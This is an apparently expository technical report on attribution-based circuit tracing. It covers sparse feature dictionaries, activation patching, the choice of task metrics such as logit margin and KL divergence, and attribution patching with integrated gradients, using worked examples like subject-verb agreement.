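# Linking features inside a language model to its benchmark performance with attribution-based circuit tracing

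## Features, benchmarks and causal effects

Attribution-based circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce its results on a task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Researchers first break the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into features, which are directions that are active on few inputs and often have a describable meaning. They then pick a task metric, a single number computed from the model's output, and use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to it. Finally, they change the features and rerun the model to check the estimates.

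### From a prompt to an answer

The next word in the unfinished sentence "The teachers near the desk" should be "are" because the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun, "desk", is singular. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used sentences of this kind in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* to connect features with task performance. The example is simple enough to follow all the way through a model.

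A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which for common English words are mostly whole words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

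Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and a head takes its input from the stream at one token and adds its output to the stream at another. In the example, attention has to carry the fact that "teachers" is plural to "desk", because the model computes the next word from the last position. MLP layers work on each position separately. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to the resulting values, called neurons, and add a weighted combination of them back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "desk" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. The model gets the example right if "are" has a higher logit than "is".

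In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a similar route in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a phrase modifying it, and a third group promoted the singular or plural verb form. The researchers traced this circuit using sentences with relative clauses ("The athlete that the managers like"), and it overlapped heavily with the circuit for phrases like "near the cars".

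### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly. BLiMP, which includes agreement sentences, is a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ only in one point of grammar, so guessing between the two sentences scores about 50%. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement sentences during training. Accuracy rose from about 50% at the 128-million-token checkpoint to above 90% at the 4-billion-token checkpoint.

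The curve shows when the model improved, but not why. It would look the same whether the model had learned to identify the subject of the sentence or had picked up shortcuts that happen to work on most of the pairs. A flat curve also doesn't show that the model has stopped changing internally. In OLMo-1B, another open model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but Bayazit and colleagues found that activations in the middle of the model kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens.

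### From neurons to features

Neurons are the obvious place to look for an explanation, but studying them gave disappointing results for years because most are polysemantic. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), they usually respond to apparently unrelated inputs. The leading explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

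*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of representing three features in two dimensions. The three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, projecting the vector onto each direction gives the full strength of the active feature and minus one half of that strength for the other two. Setting negative values to zero then recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are equally active, however, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were active. Packing features this tightly is therefore useful only if they rarely occur together.

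*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) offered a way to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature activation by a fixed direction and adds up the results. For an activation vector **x**, this gives

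$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the activation of feature *i*, **v**ᵢ is its decoder direction, **b** is a constant vector, and **ε**(**x**) is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild. Training reduces the error and penalises feature activity, so that a few features produce most of the reconstruction. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and the error still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

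The equation is exact because the error is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. So one can replace **x** with the right-hand side inside the model without changing any output, and then alter a single term. Setting a plural-noun feature to zero at "teachers" subtracts that feature's activation times its direction and leaves the rest of the vector, including the error, unchanged.

Two relatives of the SAE, transcoders and crosscoders, are important for circuit tracing. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Because its features replace the layer's nonlinear step, it is much easier to compute how an earlier feature affects a later one. A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary for several layers, models or training checkpoints, with one shared list of feature activations and separate decoder directions for each source. Researchers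 can use it to follow the same feature through training, whereas SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would each produce their own list of features.

In late 2026, researchers disputed whether all this machinery is necessary. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts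 at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. However, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The most relevant of these results for circuit tracing comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a gradient-based tracing method on them. Marks and colleagues' circuits explained most of the performance on agreement with fewer than 100 features but needed around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they used "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of the model's activations, including those in the residual stream. There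 is little reason to expect single coordinates of the stream to mean anything, because rotating it along with every matrix connected to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Neurons therefore now look like a serious alternative to learned features inside MLP layers, while some kind of dictionary still seems necessary for the residual stream.

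### Active, predictive or causal

Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns. One might claim that it is active on the agreement task, that its activity predicts success on the task, or that changing it changes the result. These claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

Activity is the easiest to establish, since it only requires reading the feature's value at "teachers", but it is also the least informative. For example, a feature for English text is active on every question in the set, whether or not the model answers correctly. A clear description of the feature does not help much either. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with parts frozen at, or held close to, their random starting values scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

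A feature can predict success on a benchmark without causing it, because prediction requires only correlation. For example, if a feature were active mostly in short sentences, and short sentences were easier, it would predict success even if it contributed nothing. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations, have the same problem. Shi and colleagues warn that a probe can predict a property the model never uses, and that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights.

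Circuit tracing is meant to establish the causal claim, for which the size of the effect matters as much as its existence. Gurnee and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, found that switching off a neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

One way to test whether a component has a causal effect is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with zero, an average or another fixed value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. For a sparse feature, however, zero means that the feature is absent. Ablation is imprecise because it removes all the information the activation carries, including information irrelevant to the question being studied.

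Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the task metric. It usually starts with a clean and a corrupted prompt that differ in one controlled respect and have different correct answers, here "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. In this example, the first run processes the singular prompt and saves its activations. The second processes the plural prompt and gives the metric, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The third repeats the plural prompt with one activation replaced by its saved singular value. If the metric falls, that activation carried some of the difference between singular and plural.

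Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, while copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ sharply. If the right answer requires two features together, corrupting either one removes the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either feature is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back but corrupting only one has no effect, so a researcher who only copied corrupted values into the clean run, one feature at a time, would miss both.

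The choice of prompts also limits which features patching can find. If a feature has the same activation on both prompts, patching it has no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on it. For example, changing "teacher" to "teachers" keeps the sentence in English, so patching will not find the features that represent English. Results for one set of prompts may not hold for another.

### From single tokens to thousands of questions

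A feature activation is a number at one token position in one prompt, while a benchmark score may summarize thousands of questions that differ in length and wording. There is no single obvious way to relate the two. When all prompts follow a template, Marks and colleagues average a feature's effect across examples at each position. Otherwise, they first sum its effects over all positions in each prompt, then average across examples. Both methods can hide differences between questions. A feature that helps on half the questions and does equal harm on the rest has an average effect near zero. Accuracy also changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so a feature may raise the logit of the right answer on every question without raising the score.

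Exact patching also takes a lot of compute, because it requires a separate run of the model for each feature on each question. Ge and colleagues worked with 98,304 features at one layer and 1,000 samples per task, which makes about 98 million combinations per task. Most features are inactive on any given prompt and need no test, but longer questions and additional layers soon bring the number of runs back up.

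The present method developed from efforts to reduce the computation needed for causal interventions and to find units worth testing. Gradient attribution, notably the integrated gradients that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, provided a way to estimate effects. Vig and colleagues in 2020, and later Finlayson, Meng and others, applied causal interventions to the internal activations of language models. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2022, combines the two by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, with only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. Marks and colleagues applied such estimates to SAE features to find sparse feature circuits. Anthropic (2025) also identifies features first and circuits second, and its attribution graphs map the connections between features for a single prompt. In the same year, Ge and colleagues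 and Bayazit and colleagues linked crosscoder features to task metrics across training checkpoints. Both groups used short, tightly controlled tasks such as subject–verb agreement. Ge and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple and attribute this to the limited abilities of the Pythia models, the quality of the dictionaries and the state of circuit tracing.

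## Turning a benchmark into a quantity that can be traced

Gradient attribution estimates how much the task metric would change if a feature's activation changed slightly. Accuracy doesn't work as that metric, because a slight change almost never affects it. A model answers a question correctly if the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong answer, is above zero. For *N* questions with margins *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on,

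$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_q > 0]$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each term is a step function of the logits, flat on both sides of zero. If a question has a margin of 0.8, a small nudge to any feature leaves the margin positive and the answer right. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero unless some margin is exactly zero, where the gradient does not exist. Every feature would get an attribution score of zero, including the ones that produced the answer.

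Researchers therefore trace a continuous quantity instead. Ge and colleagues allow any single number computed from the model's activations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) concede in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that no metric is perfect and that the metric partly defines the task.

### Margin, log probability, probability and KL divergence

For "The teachers near the desk", the margin is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", provided "is" is the wrong answer with the highest logit. When both candidates are fixed in advance, researchers call this the logit difference. It suits transformers because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the final stream. A feature that directly raises "are" relative to "is" therefore adds about the same amount to the margin whatever the other components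 do. The margin does not change when something raises both candidates equally, as a feature for verbs in general might. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

However, the margin rises both when the right answer's logit rises and when the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives on corrupted prompts, where the model puts a high probability on the wrong answer. Any intervention that damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and looks like an improvement. They recommend checking the two answers separately. With four options, the margin depends only on the strongest wrong answer, so a feature that suppresses the second-strongest gets no credit for doing so, even if a small change elsewhere would otherwise make that option the strongest.

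The log probability of the right answer can be computed without choosing a wrong answer to compare it with, but it rises with features that merely make the right kind of token more likely. It also saturates, because its slope with respect to the answer's own logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's probability. At *p* = 0.99, a feature gets a hundredth of the credit it would get near *p* = 0. Finally, the log probability doesn't determine whether the model is right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) considers a four-option question on which the right option has probability 0.4. The log probability is −0.92 however the remaining probability is divided. If the other three options share it equally, the model is right, with a margin of 0.69, but if a single wrong option takes it all,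 the model is wrong, with a margin of −0.41.

Plain probability distorts effects more. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%, so a feature's apparent importance depends on how much the other features already contribute. Probability can also miss components that hurt the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows this with indirect object identification (IOI), a task with sentences like "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave the book to", which should end in "Anna". Two attention heads in the small model GPT-2 are known to make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's clean output into a corrupted run, in which the right name had an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower this average by more than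 0.03, barely enough to pass their detection threshold. They detected both heads using the logit difference, but only one using probability.

KL divergence measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved from that of the unmodified model. It needs no answer key and detects both helpful and harmful components, but it also detects changes unrelated to the task. For example, a feature that shifts probability from "are" to "were" may have a large effect on the divergence, even though both verbs are plural. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the unmodified model, so its gradient there is also zero. Gradient methods therefore have to compute the gradient somewhere else, for instance on a corrupted input.

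KL divergence also causes numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M because some tiny probabilities were rounded to zero. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), rounding at standard 32-bit precision gave 19% of the connections in GPT-2 small a score that was negative or off by more than 10% on IOI, and 46% on another task. The 1,000 strongest connections stayed the same on both tasks, so the errors were confined to weak ones, but at 16-bit precision the IOI ranking became less reliable.

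### Equal effects on the metric, unequal effects on the score

Even with a good metric, equal changes in the metric can change accuracy by different amounts. Suppose a model answers ten questions with margins of −2.0, −1.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. Six are positive, so accuracy is 60%. The table shows what happens if an intervention shifts some or all of the margins.

| Intervention | Mean margin | Accuracy |
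|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 60% |
| Lower every margin by 0.3 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Raise every margin by 0.3 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Raise every margin by 0.6 | 1.06 | 80% |
| Lower only the largest margin, from 3.0 to 0.1 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Raise only −0.2 and −0.1, by 0.3 each | 0.52 | 80% |

Shifting the margins down loses one correct answer, while shifting them up by the same amount gains two, because one question lies just above zero and two lie just below. The last two rows show a problem with ranking features by their average effect on the margin. A feature responsible for the fifth row would have almost five times the average effect of one responsible for the sixth, but only the feature behind the sixth row would change the score.

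Accuracy is also a poor metric for dividing credit among features. If two features can each add 0.15 to the question with a margin of −0.2, neither corrects the answer alone, but together they do. Measured by accuracy, each feature has no effect on its own, and whichever is added second gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for finding components, but accept discrete ones for confirmation because accuracy is what people care about in the end. For a benchmark, this means tracing the margin first, then changing the features and counting the correct answers again.

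### Clean and corrupted pairs

The ability that a corrupted prompt isolates depends on what was changed from the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the components that identify the landmark and recall its location. Pairing it with an Italian translation isolates the components that represent the language. If the two prompts instead end in "in the city of" and "in the country of", the model retrieves a different fact about the same landmark.

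Tasks built from templates provide many such pairs. Ge and colleagues swapped singular and plural in the agreement task and changed the second mention of the subject in the IOI task. They had no natural corruption for induction, where the model must repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, so they traced the log probability of the target instead.

Most benchmark questions are more like induction in this respect. A useful twin differs from the original question in one way that changes the answer, and ideally splits into the same number of tokens so that positions line up. "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" has a twin, because "closest" can become "farthest". But no single-word change to "Why does ice float on water?" gives a question that tests the same knowledge and has a different answer. In an arithmetic word problem, changing one number may change every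 step that follows.

Mueller and colleagues faced this difficulty with ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that developers use to evaluate language models. Some of their corrupted versions change the answer letters or the order of the options. This changes the correct letter but not the science, so comparing the original and corrupted questions is useful for finding how the model gets from an option to its letter, but not for finding how it identifies the true option. Other versions change the content, which may or may not change the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues also advise choosing models that do well on both the original and corrupted questions. That rules out GPT-2 small, which got 3% on ARC, but not Llama-3.1 8B, which got 93% on the easy questions and 79% on the hard ones.

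If a prompt has no twin, one can corrupt it by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda advise against this when a twin is available. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the right name directed 58% of their attention to it. Replacing one name with another kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. Noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

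In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank model components without using corrupted prompts. They write several paraphrases of each prompt, average the gradients over them, and look for directions that the prompts for a task have in common. On twelve tasks in two small models, their rankings matched or beat those of gradient methods that use pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. However, the method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, not features, and their test of the ranking still replaces activations with corrupted ones.

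Different prompts for the same task can produce different circuits, even if the model's underlying computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used prompts with rarer or more common tokens to extract 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, but in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So if two sets of benchmark questions yield different circuits, researchers should test each circuit on the other set before concluding that the model solves them differently.

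### Long answers and generated reasoning

So far the answer has been a single token. The log probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This puts long options at a disadvantage. Five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.33, which is less than that of a one-token option at 0.4, even though each of the five tokens is twice as probable as the single one. Evaluators often correct for length when they score options, in which case a researcher who wants to explain the benchmark score has to trace the corrected quantity.

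Summing over the answer's tokens also gives credit to features that have little to do with the decision. Once a model has produced the first token of "photosynthesis", for example, the remaining tokens mostly complete the spelling. Tracing only the first token avoids this, but fails if two options begin with the same token. For exact-match scoring, where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest loss on any token of the answer. This measure is continuous, but its gradient comes only from whichever token has the largest loss.

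Benchmarks that require generated reasoning are even harder to trace. The model writes hundreds of tokens before the answer, and ordinary gradients do not pass through the discrete choice of each token. A grader then marks the final string right or wrong. These benchmarks often allow several attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a pass-at-10 of about 65%, so the score depends on the number of attempts as well as on the model.

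Tracing requires a fixed piece of text and a target within it. The most obvious target is the final answer, given the model's own reasoning. But that reasoning may already contain the result, so the trace may show little more than copying. A second option is the log probability of a complete correct solution. This includes the reasoning, but much of the value depends on wording, and a differently worded solution would be just as correct. A third is a token where a successful and a failed attempt diverge, such as the first wrong digit. This gives a sharp contrast but explains only one step. None of these targets is the benchmark score, so a causal claim about the score still requires generating new answers with the features changed.

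### Do sudden jumps come from the metric?

The difference between stepped and continuous metrics was central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps could come from the metric. If the probability *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly with scale, the chance of an exact match on a five-token answer rises roughly as *p*⁵, from 3% at *p* = 0.5 to 33% at 0.8 and 77% at 0.95. Multiple choice can have the same effect because of its threshold. In the table above, the first increase of 0.3 adds 20 points and the second adds none.

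"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. On arithmetic, the jumps in the GPT-3 family disappeared when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. The paper also used larger test sets and found that the small models performed above chance.

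Later work narrowed this conclusion. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the right choice or the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objected to the score that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to detect emergence. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the cutoff, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

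The results of Du and colleagues do not settle the matter, because probability and the Brier score are continuous but not linear in the logits. A steady rise in the margin can still look abrupt under either. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence. They randomly reset the last attention layer and output matrix of a small Qwen model 80 times and trained each version further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With 10% MMLU data, one group of models scored near 0% because they failed to follow the answer format, and the other scored 25% or above. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured log loss. On this account, a jump between two model sizes may only mean that one training run landed in the lower group and the next in the upper.

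The most direct evidence from inside a model comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. For this part of the work, they compared saved checkpoints of existing Pythia models, with ten random seeds per size. On single prompts, the probability of the right token stayed near zero and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Using probability as the metric could explain part of that jump, but copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain, which shows that a change in those patterns was behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that telling which ones reflect a change in mechanism remains an open problem. Before searching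 for a feature that explains a sudden rise in accuracy, it is therefore worth plotting the mean margin over the same checkpoints.

### Why the wrong answers matter

The 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues examined the related question of why multiple-choice accuracy often doesn't improve predictably with compute, even though pre-training loss does. They followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, in five model families and on twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Once they divided the right answer's probability by the total for the available options, only about 40% of questions exceeded 0.75. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it. The correlation weakens because the probability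 of each wrong option also changes with scale, and accuracy depends on whether any of them exceeds that of the right one.

Performance can be more orderly across a whole benchmark than on single questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the training budget on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on predicting task performance from pre-training loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

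The most worrying result for tracing is that the two kinds of metric can move in opposite directions. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies how pre-training interacts with retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more in accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, but the pattern reversed on five of them when the metric was the likelihood of the right answer alone. The Brier score, which takes the competing options into account, mostly agreed with accuracy. A feature that raises the log probability of right answers may therefore leave a multiple-choice score unchanged, or even lower it, if it raises a wrong option more. This is a good reason to trace the margin on such benchmarks, even where the log probability gives a smoother curve.

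## Computing a feature's attribution score

An attribution score estimates how the task metric would change if one feature had a different value. Activation patching measures this change directly. If giving the plural-noun feature at "teachers" its value from the singular prompt lowers the margin of "are" over "is" from 2.0 to 1.4, the feature contributed 0.6. For a metric *m*, a clean prompt *x* and a corrupted prompt *x̃*, the exact contribution of feature *i* is

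$$c_i = m(x) - m\big(x \mid f_i \leftarrow f_i(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The arrow means that feature *i* takes its corrupted value and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. In this report, a positive score means the feature raises the metric. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so such features have negative effects in their notation.

Every such measurement requires one forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers this acceptable for small models or coarse components, such as the whole residual stream at one position, but not for individual neurons or large models. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and a feature dictionary for a single layer can contain three times as many features.

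### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one linear estimate. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line with the same slope. Applied to the metric as a function of one feature's activation, it gives

$$m\big(x \mid f_i \leftarrow f_i(\tilde{x})\big) \approx m(x) + \big[f_i(\tilde{x}) - f_i(x)\big]\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

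Subtracting this from *m*(*x*) gives the attribution score:

$$\text{attr}_i = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Suppose the plural feature has an activation of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the margin rises by 0.18 per unit of activation near the clean value. The score is then 3 × 0.18 = 0.54, close to the measured 0.6.

The saving in computation comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. One backward pass gives the metric's derivative with respect to every intermediate value in the model. A researcher needs only one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass on the clean prompt to get the gradients, however many features there are.

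### Making features part of the computation

Researchers must add features to the model as variables before they can differentiate with respect to them, because the original model has no variable for a feature such as "plural noun". They do this by replacing the activation vector at some layer with its exact decomposition into features, a constant and the reconstruction error.

By the chain rule, the gradient for feature *i* is the dot product of its decoder direction **v**ᵢ with the gradient for the whole vector. For example, in two dimensions, a metric gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a feature direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a feature gradient of 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. After the backward pass computes the vector's gradient, multiplying it by the decoder matrix gives the gradients for all 98,304 features in a dictionary like that of Ge and colleagues.

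Keeping the error term is important because without it, the later layers would receive only the reconstruction, and the scores would apply to a slightly different model with different outputs. The error can also be scored by multiplying its change between the two prompts by the gradient. In attribution patching, the scores of all the features and the error add up to the score of the whole vector. If the vector scores 1.5 and the features add up to 1.2, the dictionary has missed 0.3 of the estimated effect. Marks and colleagues include the errors in their circuits for this reason.

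Ge and colleagues use two forms of the score. For agreement and IOI, which have corrupted prompts, they multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, as above. For induction, which has no natural corruption, they multiply it by the activation itself:

$$\text{attr}_i = f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by its gradient estimates the effect of removing the feature, because it amounts to using zero as the corrupted value. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts can rank features very differently. For example, a feature for English text with an activation of 4 on both prompts scores four times its gradient with the first method and zero with the second. Ge and colleagues prefer the difference where they can compute it, because it leaves out most of the components that keep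 the model working in general. They also argue that the linear approximation is more trustworthy for the smaller change that remains.

Neither form of the score depends on how the dictionary scales its features. Doubling a feature's activation while halving its decoder vector halves the gradient, so the product of activation and gradient stays the same. Because the checkpoints in a crosscoder share their feature activations, differences in a feature's score between checkpoints come mostly from its decoder vector and from how strongly the rest of the model responds to that vector.

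### Saturation and integrated gradients

A straight line is a poor approximation if the metric levels off. Suppose a metric depends on one feature as

$$m(f) = 1 - e^{-f}$$

and the feature has an activation of 3. Removing it lowers the metric from 0.950 to 0, so its true effect is 0.950. But the curve is almost flat at 3, with a slope of 0.050, and activation times gradient gives only 0.149. The feature has already had nearly all the effect it can have, so a small change in it hardly matters, and the gradient measures only small changes.

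Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. With the corrupted activations as the baseline, the score of feature *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{f(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\,[f(x) - f(\tilde{x})]} d\alpha$$

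Every feature has its baseline value at α = 0 and its actual value at α = 1. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points along the path. With five points at the midpoints of equal intervals (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7), the average gradient in the example is 0.312, which gives a score of 0.936.

Published implementations use interval endpoints instead of midpoints. Marks et al. and Ge et al. use ten evenly spaced points that include the baseline but not the actual value, while Hanna et al. use five that include the actual value but not the baseline. The table applies each spacing to the example.

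| Estimate | Where the slope is taken | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | – | 0.950 |
| Activation times gradient | 3 | 0.149 |
| IG, five midpoints | 0.3, 0.9, …, 2.7 | 0.936 |
| IG, five points including the actual value | 0.6, 1.2, …, 3.0 | 0.693 |
| IG, ten points including the baseline | 0, 0.3, …, 2.7 | 1.100 |
| Average of the slopes at both ends | 0 and 3 | 1.575 |

If the curve flattens, using points nearer the baseline makes the score too high, and using points nearer the actual value makes it too low. Using midpoints would take no extra computation. The errors matter less if researchers only need a ranking, because the same spacing tends to shift many features' scores in the same direction.

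IG's main theoretical advantage is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in the metric between the baseline and the actual input. At each point on the path, the metric's rate of change is the sum of each feature's rate of change times the metric's gradient with respect to that feature. Adding up these rates along the path gives the total change, and IG keeps a separate total for each feature. For features from a dictionary, completeness requires the reconstruction error to move along the path too and receive its own score. Completeness also holds only for the exact integral. Hanna and colleagues note that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral to within 5%.

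A complete set of scores does not necessarily give the effect of changing each feature alone. If the metric is the product of two features that both go from 0 to 1, IG splits the joint effect between them and gives each a score of 0.5. Patching changes one feature and leaves the others as they are, so it would show that removing either feature lowers the metric by 1.0.

Several sets of axioms lead to IG. One set requires completeness, linearity, a score of zero for any feature the function ignores, identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, and equal treatment of interchangeable features. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. The axioms therefore do not show that a straight path is right for a language model, where points between two real activations may not correspond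 to any possible text.

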